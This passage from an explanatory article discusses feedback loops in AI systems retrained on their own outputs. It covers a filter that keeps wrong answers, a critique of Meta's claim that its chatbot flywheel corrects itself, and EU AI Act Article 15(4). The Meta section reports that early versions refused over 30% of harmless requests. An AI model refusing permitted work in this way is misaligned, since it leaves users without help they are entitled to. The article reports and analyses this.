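An audit then finds that 83% of the kept answers and 76% of the discarded ones are wrong. The filter is therefore keeping wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, with k at about 1.2, which suggests that the feedback is skewed. The reviewers also find that nearly all the complaints mentioning "16 weeks" are among the discarded cases, so they would not be used to build the next version.

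The retraining results suggest removing the old records first, which would quickly reduce the error from 80% to 35%. But if the company stopped there and k remained at 1.2, the error could climb back to 57% within five rounds. The company also has to correct the logged answers, check new answers against the policy page before keeping them, and use the complaints as evidence against the old figure.

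### Meta's claim that its process corrects itself

Nie and colleagues describe their process as "self-correcting" and "fundamentally stable and convergent". They tracked 12 features of the characters' responses over 15 versions and found that temporary problems usually faded within a few rounds. In versions 5 and 6, for example, the characters refused more than 30% of harmless requests on internal traffic. By version 15, the rate had fallen to about 20% on internal traffic and from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic. The share of long, unformatted blocks of text also fell by more than half.

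These improvements show that a flywheel doesn't have to get worse with each round, but people made many of the corrections, including the one for overuse of emojis. To stop characters from repeating themselves endlessly, engineers changed the training and added a penalty for long responses, which cut the rate of such loops by 57.8%. Nie and colleagues partly acknowledge this human role when they say the process needs thorough monitoring and effective solutions.

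The paper has no comparison in which the cycle continued without these interventions, so it can't show that the process is stable by itself. In Meta's own emoji experiment, the number of emojis more than doubled during training, which suggests that the process is not stable by itself.

The evidence also covers only what the team measured and chose to fix. The 12 characteristics don't include factual accuracy or the use of outdated information. Version 7 scored 66.6% on a set of basic programming problems, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model it came from. Meta accepted some losses of this kind because it was training for conversation, but these losses show that a measured decline doesn't correct itself when nobody makes it a priority. It is more accurate to say that Meta's engineers can correct many visible faults within a few rounds.

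### What Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market or enter service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

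The article doesn't prescribe a test, a threshold or a share of independent data. A developer could use reference sets, audits and holdouts as evidence that it has dealt with the risk, but none of them guarantees compliance.

Many of the products described so far probably fall outside this rule. The Act's high-risk category for employment covers systems that select job applicants, monitor workers or make decisions about their working conditions, promotion or dismissal. An assistant that only explains the leave policy probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides on leave requests might be.

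The 2024 text of the Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as employment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the latest consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.
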